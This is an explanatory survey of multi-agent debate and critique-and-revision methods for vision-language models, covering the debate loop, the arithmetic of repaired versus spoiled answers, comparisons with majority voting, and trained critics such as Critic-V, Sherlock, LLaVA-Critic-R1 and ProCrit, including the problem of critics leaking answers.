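# Multi-agent debate with critique and revision for vision-language models

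## How a debate with critique and revision works

In multi-agent debate, several AI models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, criticise each other's answers, and then answer again. After one or more rounds, a vote, a formula or a judge picks the final answer. Researchers built the first versions in 2023 for text-only language models and have since applied the procedure to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text.

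Much of the work on VLMs uses visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. VLMs often answer wrongly because they misread the image. In a debate, a second model's criticism sometimes corrects these mistakes and sometimes leads the first model to drop a correct answer. The practical questions are which happens more often and whether the result justifies the extra computation.

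### From image to answer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers). A VLM has to convert images into the same form. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design as a vision encoder, a large language model, and a module that aligns the encoder's output with the language model.

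In a common version of this design, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches. A 336 × 336 pixel image with 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also carries some information about the area around the patch. The alignment module converts these vectors into the format of the language model's own tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

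A VLM's errors can come from both its vision encoder and its language model. The encoder's vectors may contain little information about a thin object or a small digit. Many encoders learned by matching pictures to captions, which seldom mention details such as how many forks lie on a table or which way a cup's handle points. The language model, meanwhile, has learned from its training text what is usually true, such as that bananas are yellow and dogs have four legs. When the visual information is weak, the VLM tends to give the usual answer even if the image does not support it, an error known as hallucination.

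Copies of one VLM share an encoder and the same expectations, so they tend to misread an image in the same way, which makes it harder for them to correct each other through debate. Agents also normally give their criticism as text, which can direct a model to re-examine part of the image but cannot restore detail that the encoder lost.

### The loop

An agent, in this literature, is one model instance with its own prompt and role. The basic loop has five steps.

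1. Each agent receives the image and the question and writes an answer, usually with its reasoning, before it has access to any other agent's answer.
2. The agents exchange answers. In many systems one or more of them act as critics, which means that they assess another agent's answer and put into words what is wrong with it. Other systems skip the separate criticism and simply paste the other answers into each agent's prompt.
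3. In a revision round, each agent answers the question again with the criticism or the other answers in its prompt.
4. A stopping rule ends the exchange: after a fixed number of rounds, when all agents agree, or when a judge decides that the matter is settled.
5. An aggregation rule turns the agents' last answers into one. The most common rule is a majority vote, and some systems use a judge or a formula that weights the answers.

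*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalises debate as follows. Agent *i* produces a first answer y(i, 0). In round *t* it produces y(i, t) from the question and the round *t* − 1 answers of the agents it can observe. After *T* rounds the final answer is V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T)), where V returns the most frequent answer. With *T* = 0 this is a plain vote. Depending on the design, each agent may see every answer or only a few neighbours' answers, or a central agent may merge them all. In the version tested in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), each agent gets its own previous answer along with the others', and an extra model call summarises the answers if they are too long for the prompt.

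Designs also differ in tone. In collaborative debate the agents seek agreement, and in adversarial debate the prompt tells some of them to oppose. Telling agents to oppose reliably makes them voice disagreement, but they may still keep their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave committees of two or three models 50 opinion questions. Under friendly instructions, 70.7 to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet agents ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy, but it is a reason not to count objections as revisions.

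In an invented example, a photograph shows a table laid for four, with four plates and four knives but only three forks, because the place by the window has none. Three copies of one VLM answer the question "How many forks are on the table?" Agent A answers three. Agents B and C answer four, the usual number for such a table, so a vote at this point would return four. A then writes that the place by the window has a knife and a napkin but no fork. B and C process the image again with that sentence in their prompts, and both change their answers to three, which makes the vote unanimous and correct.

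Suppose instead that A and B start with three and only C starts with four. A vote at this point would return three. C objects that the others have missed a fork by the window, half under the napkin, with its handle showing. The handle belongs to the knife, but the two look alike at this image size, and C's objection is specific and fits what dinner tables are usually like. A and B change to four, and the vote is now unanimous for the wrong answer. C's false objection has the same form as A's true one, and the loop itself has no step that distinguishes them. If all three agents had started with four, none would have objected, and a loop that stops on agreement would have ended immediately with the wrong answer.

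### Origins

The critique and revision steps come from work on single models. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses separate prompts to have one language model write a draft, give specific feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt. The cycle ends after a set number of passes (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Across seven tasks, on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

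In mathematics, scores barely changed. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was in effect "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5%. The models could therefore fix some errors once these were pointed out, but they had trouble finding them, and a second agent might help with that.

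Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, replaced self-review with debate among several agents, usually three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. Each copy receives the others' full solutions and a request to update its own response. The agents generally reach agreement without a separate critic or judge. On arithmetic problems, debate scored 81.8%, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. On grade-school word problems, the scores were 85.0%, 77.0% and 81.0%, respectively. In some cases, the group reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one, which a vote over the first answers could not do. Prompts that made the agents less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

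In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) observed that a model reviewing its own answer mostly repeats it, even when it is wrong. They called this problem "degeneration of thought" and addressed it with two opposed debaters and a judge. The prompt for the negative side states that it disagrees with the affirmative side and asks for reasons and an answer. After each round, the judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If there is still no correct solution after the last round, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

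One of their test questions asks how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The intuitive answer is three, but the negative debater found the correct answer, four. On 200 such trick questions, debate raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while self-consistency (sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common) reached 29.5%. The debaters needed to oppose each other only moderately for the design to work, and the judge favoured the side that ran on the same model as itself. The gain has not carried over well to newer models, on which Li and colleagues found this kind of adversarial debate less reliable than collaborative debate, with both text and images.

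"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety that is easily confused with this one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents state answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the more useful true information. The game is zero-sum and is used to train the agents, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

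The one experiment with machine debaters in "AI safety via debate" used images. Two agents that could see a handwritten digit argued for different labels by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels in total, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9% on pixels the debaters chose. The agents did not revise their answers. Self-Refine has no opponent or judge. In the method of Du and colleagues, all the agents have the same information and try to agree. The method of Liang and colleagues seems closest because it has two sides and a judge, but its judge is another language model that sees the same question, no training takes place, and the debate is used to produce an answer.

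### When revision raises accuracy

Revision can correct wrong answers and make right answers wrong, but the change in overall accuracy shows only the net effect. Two rates measure these effects separately. The positive correction ratio (PCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after revision, and the negative correction ratio (NCR) is the share of initially right answers that become wrong.

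Suppose a model starts with accuracy *a*. Of all questions, a share 1 − *a* starts wrong, and revision repairs a fraction PCR of those. A share *a* starts right, and revision spoils a fraction NCR of those. Hence

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·PCR − a·NCR.

The change is positive when (1 − a)·PCR is larger than a·NCR, which rearranges to

a < PCR / (PCR + NCR).

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that the first equation is an accounting identity. It makes no assumption about how models work, and it holds for any set of questions scored right or wrong before and after. The names vary between papers, and Reitich uses "correction" and "corruption". *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

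With PCR at 0.30 and NCR at 0.10, the break-even point is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The arithmetic for 1,000 questions is as follows.

| Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 120 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 0.66 | +6 |
| 0.75 | 75 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 0.78 | −2 |
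| 0.95 | 15 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 0.87 | −8 |

In every row, revision is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. It helps the weak model but harms the strong one, because the strong model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. According to Reitich, revision breaks even when the repair rate (PCR) equals the spoiling rate (NCR) times a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision. This multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, if revision spoils more than one right answer in 19, even repairing every wrong answer would not make up the loss.

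The table is not a forecast, because real models' two rates change as they improve, but the effect has been measured. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight language models revise their own answers without outside help. On yes/no questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. It still lost 1.1 points because it started at 89%, just above its break-even point of about 87%. On the grade-school maths set GSM8K, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35.0% but spoiled 19.1%, and it gained 25.5 points from a start of 17.4%. That start is suspiciously low, since Choi and colleagues measured the same model at about 74% on GSM8K questions. Part of the gain may therefore come from a poor first prompt or from faulty extraction of the first answers.

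The rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones are not fixed either. Reitich gave each of two models the other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. With Mistral's solutions in its prompt, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Whose criticism a model receives can therefore matter as much as how well it revises.

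Many papers report only accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to determine the two rates. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after it reviewed its own work. Reitich shows that this result fits anything from 0 repairs and 8 spoiled answers, where PCR is 0, to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled answers, where PCR is 1.

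If the rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy toward the break-even point, PCR / (PCR + NCR). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this for the probability of answering a single question correctly, and the same algebra applies to accuracy over a whole set. Each round changes accuracy from *a* to PCR + (1 − PCR − NCR)·*a*. With the rates above, a model that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72, and one that starts at 0.80 goes to 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, so both approach 0.75. The theory assumes that each round depends only on the latest answer. Debating agents often have the whole exchange in their prompts, so constant rates are a rougher approximation for them.

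### What to compare a debate with

Beating a single answer from one of its agents is weak evidence that a debate helps, because a vote over the same number of independent answers would also beat a single answer. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers. Huang and colleagues reran the method of Du and colleagues with the same prompts on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using GPT-3.5. A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate scored 83.2% after one revision round (six answers) and 83.0% after two (nine answers). Self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent answers, scored 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. The original comparison used a vote over only three answers, which debate does slightly outperform (82.5% for the vote). The objection to that comparison still applies, although the models are long out of date.

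Debates between different models should be compared with a vote among the same models without any exchange, as well as with self-consistency on one of them. A mixed group may do well because one member is strong or because its members make different mistakes, and a plain vote over their first answers would gain much of the same benefit. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote on seven text benchmarks, using five copies of one model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate variants 73.8%, and the plain vote 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate beat the vote on some individual benchmarks, such as commonsense questions with Qwen (85.7% against 83.0%).

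They also offer a theory to explain this. In their model, each agent holds a set of weights over the possible answers and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a neighbour gives it. If the neighbours give the right answer with probability *p*, then on average a share *p* of the new weight goes to it. The expected share stays at *p* through every round, so repairs and spoiled answers cancel on average. The proof holds for agents that only count answers. It leaves out the reasons that criticism is supposed to add for favouring the right answer over the wrong one, such as the missing fork by the window. The result is therefore best read as a baseline that a debate has to beat by making its criticism informative.

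Debate has room to improve on majority voting, which picks whichever answer the agents give most often, even if it is wrong. If a VLM wrongly answers "four forks" in 60% of samples, more samples only make the vote more likely to return that answer. A sound objection is one of the few things that could overturn it. Qian cites work comparing methods at equal compute, in which debate or other ways of combining answers win at some budgets and self-consistency wins at others.

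The baseline also has to get equally good instructions. On a task that asks for a text containing a long list of given words, Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0%. Its feedback prompt required every word to be included, and Huang and colleagues moved that requirement into the first prompt. The first answers then scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. The revision loop must also run without the answer key. When the key was used to decide which answers to revise, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a commonsense test. Without the key, one round of self-correction lowered its score to 38.1%.

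Counting answers still understates the computation debate uses, since every revising agent must also process the other agents' text. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate among ten identical agents with a control in which agents received the same revision prompt but didn't see their peers' answers. This control separates the effect of other agents' arguments from the effect of answering again. Across three text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the control for equal or lower accuracy, and up to 28,631 tokens on a single problem.

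## Critic-V: training one model to criticise another's answers

In the Self-Refine experiments, models had trouble finding their own errors. *Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei et al., CVPR 2025) trains a second model to find errors. One VLM, the Reasoner, answers a question about an image. Another VLM, the Critic, receives the image, question and answer, and writes a critique. The Reasoner then answers again with the critique in its prompt. Only the Reasoner gives answers, so its last answer is final and no vote is needed.

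The preprint *Critic-V* (2024) lists its prompts in an appendix. The Critic is prompted to critique the answer and identify its weaknesses. The Reasoner's second prompt consists of a heading ("Reflection on former answer"), the critique and the original question. It doesn't include the first answer, but that answer may still have been in context because the exchange ran as a conversation. The process can repeat until the Critic is satisfied or a limit is reached. The experiments used two rounds, which means one revision, and none of the ablations varied the number of rounds.

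### Errors made to order

Training a critic requires wrong answers and both good and bad critiques of them. To create the wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues took questions with known correct answers from existing VQA datasets and had GPT-4o insert one to five false details into each answer. Three other VLMs (GLM-4V-9B, GPT-4o mini and MiniCPM-V) then listed the errors they found in each altered answer. Because the researchers knew which errors GPT-4o had inserted, they could score these critiques automatically.

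In one example, the question is what holds up a public market's sign, and the correct answer is a metal structure. GPT-4o's version includes a giant golden octopus, a clock that shows fortune-cookie messages and a voice that narrates facts about the market. The higher-scoring critique denies each of these in a full sentence. The lower-scoring one is a list of five fragments, including "clock displaying time and messages", which combines a true detail with a false one.

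The main part of the score is the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap. If *G* is the set of inserted errors and *C* the set of errors in the critique, then

J(G, C) = |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C| = |G ∩ C| / (|G| + |C| − |G ∩ C|).

Suppose GPT-4o inserts four errors and a critique lists five, of which three match. The union has 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 members, so the index is 3/6 = 0.5. A critique that lists twelve errors, including all four inserted ones, scores only 4/12 ≈ 0.33. Long critiques tend to contain quibbles, which lower the index.

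GPT-4o also marks each critique from 0 to 10 for coverage, accuracy and clarity. The final score is the Jaccard index plus 0.1 times this mark, so the critique with an index of 0.5 and a mark of 8 scores 1.3. Zhang and colleagues describe the mark as a regularisation term, but it can add up to 1 to the score, as much as the index can. GPT-4o, which creates the errors, therefore also strongly influences which critiques count as good.

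This produced 29,012 training samples. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones VLMs make. A golden octopus is implausible even without seeing the image, whereas a wrong count of forks on a dinner table is usually plausible. Some planted errors are subtler. In an example with a road sign, GPT-4o changed the speed limit from 50 to 65 miles per hour, though it also added a warning about wild ponies.

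### Learning from pairs of critiques

The Critic starts as a copy of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM with about 7 billion parameters, and learns from pairs of critiques by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair the loss is

L = −log σ( β·log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β·log[π(l) / π₀(l)] ).

Here *w* is the better critique and *l* the worse one, π is the probability that the Critic in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1.0, controls how strongly a departure from the starting model affects the loss.

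Before training, π and π₀ are equal, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training makes the better critique twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. The Critic thus learns to write critiques like the higher-scoring ones. The loss does not depend on whether a Reasoner that receives the critique then answers correctly.

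Much of the paper's notation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns from rewards. In standard actor-critic methods, the critic estimates how good the actor's actions are, and those estimates are used to update the actor's weights. Zhang and colleagues write this kind of update for the Reasoner, with a gradient, a reward and a learning rate. They then replace the weights with the prompt and the gradient with the critique.

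The implementation is simpler, since the Reasoner's weights never change and the system uses no reward while answering questions. The "learning rate" of 1.0 means that the whole critique goes into the prompt. The Critic is trained beforehand on a fixed dataset.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the Critic with three Reasoners, all small models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than current VLMs. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after one critique.

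| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealWorldQA | 70.1 → 74.9 | 58.1 → 62.1 | 50.7 → 63.5 |
| MMStar | 60.7 → 56.2 | 37.1 → 41.4 | 32.2 → 38.4 |
| MMBench | 80.7 → 82.8 | 73.5 → 79.0 | 68.4 → 73.8 |
| SEEDBench | 74.7 → 76.5 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 65.6 → 70.1 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 74.5 | 61.7 → 67.1 | 60.8 → 65.2 |
| MMT-Bench | 60.4 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 53.6 | 36.0 → 47.4 |
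| MathVista | 61.4 → 73.2 | 35.3 → 53.1 | 37.8 → 53.1 |
| MathVerse | 25.8 → 32.9 | 18.4 → 28.9 | 26.0 → 30.5 |

Accuracy rose in 23 of 24 comparisons. The average gain was 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 6.9 for DeepSeek-VL-7B and 8.1 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The paper gives LLaVA's MMT-Bench score after revision as 47.4 in one table and 49.7 in another. All three models gained most on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about figures and charts.

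Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers the critiques corrected or how many they made wrong, but the net changes in score give a minimum for each. Qwen2-VL-7B began with 38.6% of its MathVista answers wrong and gained 11.8 points, so it must have corrected at least 31% of those answers. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen so that the image matters, its score fell by 4.5 points, so it must have changed at least 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. The paper doesn't explain this drop.

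Two ablations check where Qwen2-VL-7B's gains come from. One replaces the Critic with an untrained Qwen2-VL-7B, which amounts to Self-Refine. The other keeps the special wording of the question prompt but drops the critique.

| Setting | MathVista | MMT-Bench | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.4 | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Special prompt only | 61.8 | 59.0 | 81.0 |
| Untrained critic | 63.4 | 57.8 | 82.1 |
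| Trained Critic | 73.2 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

On MathVista, nearly all of the gain depends on the Critic's training. On MMBench, the untrained critic already gets two thirds of it.

Zhang and colleagues do not compare Critic-V with a vote over several answers. They consider the extra computation small because the average critique is only 30 to 85 tokens long, depending on the benchmark, but they count only the critique's text. The full procedure makes three model calls instead of the baseline's one, and each call has to process the image. A fairer baseline would be self-consistency with three answers, sampled with more randomness than the near-deterministic setting used in the experiments.

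### Does the critique carry the answer?

The Critic is trained from Qwen2-VL-7B, a much stronger model than LLaVA-v1.5-7B. If the Critic works out the answer and includes it in the critique, LLaVA can copy it. This answer leakage would raise LLaVA's score without any contribution from the criticism itself.

In both of the paper's case studies, the Critic leaks the correct answer. In one, LLaVA answers that the capital of Oregon is Portland, and the Critic replies that it is Salem. In the other, a multiple-choice question about instruments on a stage, the Critic states that the correct answer is C.

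The scores are also what one would expect from leakage. Even with the Critic's help, both weaker Reasoners score below Qwen2-VL-7B alone on all eight benchmarks except MathVerse. On MathVista, for example, LLaVA with the Critic scores 53.1%, while Qwen2-VL-7B alone scores 61.4%. Anyone who can run the Critic could usually get better answers by using Qwen2-VL-7B, the model it came from. Similarly, in Reitich's experiment with worked solutions, Mistral became about as accurate as Llama when its prompt included Llama's solutions.

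Leakage from a stronger base model can't explain why Qwen2-VL-7B gains, since it and the Critic began as the same model. But training may have made the Critic better at answering as well as at criticising, in which case its critiques could still leak better answers. Two controls would help to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues ran neither. The trained Critic could answer the benchmark questions alone, and the Reasoner could receive the Critic's answer without any criticism. If the answer alone helped just as much, the critique would be adding nothing.

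The same problem occurred in text-only mathematics. In *DeepCritic* (2025), critics had to stop at the first wrong step of a solution, and the original model then revised the solution. One critic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often continued to the end and produced the right answer. The researchers marked its revision results as biased because those results partly measured the critic's own ability to solve the problems.

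Some designs do not separate criticism from help. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), an "expert model" writes its critique from the image and the question, without seeing the answer it is supposed to criticise. Any gain must therefore come from hints about the problem. Such a gain would show that consulting a second model is useful, but it would be little evidence that the model can find errors.

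*Beyond Seeing* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids the critic to give an answer. It asks the critic for remaining hallucinations, unsupported additions and correct details that the rewrite has removed, and the revision prompt warns that the critic may be wrong. The researchers did not use this branch in their judged experiments, so its effect is unknown. Even with such a rule, an objection can reveal an answer. If the critic objects to a count of four forks, three may be the only plausible alternative, and any objection to a yes/no answer implies the opposite answer.

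### Sherlock: the same critiques on reasoning models

The models in the Critic-V experiments had no special training in long reasoning. *Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) tested critiques on two models that had such training. LLaVA-CoT learned from 100,000 worked examples to write a summary, an image description, a chain of reasoning and a conclusion. VL-Rethinker learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Each model answered the questions in MMStar and MathVista, received a critique from either Critic-V's Critic or a Qwen2.5-VL-7B not trained as a critic, and answered again. Accuracy stayed near its original level and in some cases fell, and the choice of critic made little difference.

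Another experiment by Ding and Zhang suggests that these models are hard to correct because they mostly build on a wrong statement once it is in the reasoning chain. They had a language model corrupt one step in the first half of a chain, and the VLM then continued from there. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. On MathVista, only about 10% of the continuations contained a word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal reconsideration. Of those, LLaVA-CoT got 27.9% right and VL-Rethinker got 63.8% right.

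Ding and Zhang then trained their own model, also called Sherlock, to revise its answers, starting from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Each training pair contains a good chain of reasoning and a worse version. To make the worse version, the researchers cut the good chain at a random point, add noise to the image and let the model continue. The model learns to rewrite only the faulty part and to leave good answers unchanged. After training on 20,000 annotated examples, it continues training on pairs of its own first answers and revisions, using only questions for which three successive revisions agree.

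This model does respond to criticism, and for it the choice of critic matters. The average in the table covers eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average | MathVista | MMStar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sherlock, first answer | 64.1 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| Critiques from LLaVA-Critic | 62.9 | 52.6 | 58.7 |
| Critiques from Critic-V | 63.2 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| Critiques from untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9 | 55.5 | 59.3 |
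| Majority vote over 8 answers | 65.1 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| Three rounds of self-correction | 65.4 | 54.0 | 59.0 |

The two trained critics lowered the average score, while a newer general-purpose model used as a critic, without critic training, raised it. A plain vote scored slightly higher than any of the three critics, but self-correction scored higher than the vote and took half the inference time. Critic-V slightly lowered the score on MathVista and slightly raised it on MMStar, almost the reverse of the original result for Qwen2-VL-7B.

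Both papers can be right if, as Ding and Zhang argue, the weaker critics can't handle long chains of reasoning. That fits Critic-V's training data, in which the errors are false details planted in a short answer. In a long chain, every statement about the image may be true and the mistake may lie in an inference between two of them. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the different results, because Sherlock began at 52.0% on MathVista, below Qwen2-VL-7B's 61.4%, and so had more wrong answers to repair.

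The format of the prompt probably matters too. The score of LlamaV-o1, another reasoning model, fell from 63.4% to 48.2% when Ding and Zhang merely asked it to improve its answers. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with the way it had learned to reason. A critique is an equally unfamiliar input for a model trained only to go from question to conclusion. Testing Critic-V on one base model, with and without training in long reasoning, would separate these explanations, but neither paper includes such a test.

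Sherlock's self-correction worked better when the critic also decided whether to revise. Ding and Zhang added a verifier called MM-Verify, which checks each answer and either accepts it, ending the process, or passes a critique to the next round. On MathVista this scored 55.9% and took 8.7 GPU hours, compared with 54.0% and 13.2 hours for self-correction without the verifier. A vote among answers that had passed the verifier scored 55.1% and took 40.2 hours. Stopping early saves computation and leaves fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

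Whether a critic helps also depends on the kind of question. In *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026), LLaVA-Critic checked individual reasoning steps. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 67.5% on CV-Bench-2D and from 57.3% to 61.1% on MMStar, but fell from 56.1% to 52.7% on 3DSRBench, a test of 3D spatial reasoning.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1: a critic that answers better

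Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, reused about 40,000 training examples from LLaVA-Critic. Each example has an image, a question, two answers and a label for the better answer, which came from people or from GPT. Wang and colleagues discarded GPT's reasons, which were also in the original data, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason through the comparison and name the better answer. The training did not include writing critiques for another model to act on. Nine tenths of the reward depended on matching the label and one tenth on following the output format.

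Training improved the model's judgements, as intended, and, less expectedly, its own answers to ordinary questions. The paper's headline figure is a 5.7% relative gain in the average score over 26 benchmarks, from 54.28 to 57.38, or 3.1 points. The average leaves out two of these benchmarks, which are for computer-using agents, and includes two that measure judging. On the remaining 22, the gain works out at about 2.8 points.

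Part of the improvement could have come from the habit of reasoning before answering. To check, Wang and colleagues trained a version rewarded only for the format. It averaged 54.72, so most of the gain depends on the comparisons themselves. The difference was clearest on perception and general VQA, where the base model scored 58.6, the format-only version 57.4 and the full version 60.7. A model has to check the picture to choose between two descriptions of it, and Wang and colleagues think this practice improved its perception.

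Results depend on both the method and the order of training. Training the same base model to imitate GPT's written judgements on the 40,000 comparisons lowered its average to 53.56. Reinforcement learning on ordinary questions had made a related model, ThinkLite-VL-7B, worse at judging (57.2, compared with 61.3 for the base model), but critic training afterwards raised its judging score to 64.9 and slightly improved its answers.

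These results show that critic training can improve a model's own answers, which makes leakage in Critic-V harder to rule out. They don't prove that this happened in Critic-V, which used a different method, DPO on written critiques. They also show that a strong model's critiques don't automatically transfer its knowledge to the model it criticises. Wang and colleagues measured a score of 67.8% on MathVista for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it answers directly. Its critiques raised Sherlock's score only from 52.0% to 55.5%, less than a quarter of the way to 67.8%, even allowing for some difference between the two test set-ups.

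Wang and colleagues had their critic choose among finished answers instead of asking for revisions. The model answered each question 128 times, then compared the answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. The average score across five benchmarks was 54.9% for a single answer, 58.3% for a majority vote over the 128 answers, 59.4% when the untrained base model selected the answer and 64.0% when the trained critic did. On MathVision, the majority vote scored 32.9% and the trained critic 44.1%.

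The tournament takes more compute than the vote because it needs 127 comparisons on top of the 128 answers. But the vote had stopped improving at between 16 and 64 answers, so more compute would have helped it little. The critic, like the vote, fell well short of the 93.9% of cases in which at least one of the 128 answers was right, although some of those right answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice and each had so many attempts.

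### Critics trained on the outcome of the revision

Critic-V's training scores a critique by the planted errors it identifies, whereas *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores it by its effect on the answer. The task in *ProCrit* is to decide whether a captioned picture is sarcastic, such as a photo of a traffic jam in a downpour with the caption "what a perfect day". One model drafts an answer with reasons, a second model critiques the draft, and the first model writes a new answer. Both models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

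While the critic trains, a frozen copy of the answering model revises its draft answer in response to each critique. The critic gets a reward of +1 if a wrong answer becomes correct, −1 if the answer changes to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. On questions with two possible answers, the average of this reward equals the change in accuracy. The critic gets further rewards for using the required format and for giving correct drafts higher scores than wrong ones.

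On the main test set, the drafts had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 81.1. When the answering model revised without a critic, the score fell to 75.9. Revision with a critic trained only on examples gave 81.5, and with a critic also trained with reinforcement learning, 83.1. Without the reward for repairing answers, the score was 82.6, so that reward accounts for about half a point. On a test set from Reddit, a source neither model had trained on, revision lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7.

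These gains can't come from a stronger base model, but they could come from critiques that leak the answer. When a question has only two possible answers, a critique that calls the draft wrong implies that the other answer is right. The critic may be acting as a second classifier, and combining its judgments with the drafts might work as well as revision. Xu and colleagues do not test this.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) raises a related objection to rewards based on the final response, which is that the model might have improved on a second attempt without the critique. The critic in that work earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the other model acts on the advice, and the response improves in the respect the critic named. The method is for open-ended tasks without a checkable answer, but this condition would suit VQA too.

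Other trained critics from 2026 differ in how much of the answer they could leak to the model they criticise. The critic in *PhyCritic* (2026) answers the question itself before it compares two responses, and its training rewards both steps. Having its own answer gives it a firmer basis for judging, but it could also pass that answer on. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026), a critic called PERCEVAL marks the words in a response that don't match the image, which reveals less than correcting them would. The system then cuts the response off and has the model write the rest again.

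A critic can also check the evidence before the model answers. *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, without further training, in two roles. A Locator crops parts of the image that might contain the answer, and a Critic judges whether the crops are sufficient and, if not, requests others. On V*, a set of 191 questions about details in complex images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8% when it answered directly, 89.2% with the Locator alone and 92.7% with both.

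When the Critic also received the Locator's written reasoning, accuracy dropped to 87.2%, below the score without any Critic. Bousselham and colleagues found that wrong explanations had led the Critic to accept bad evidence. Critic-V's Critic always works from the Reasoner's text, so it runs the same risk.

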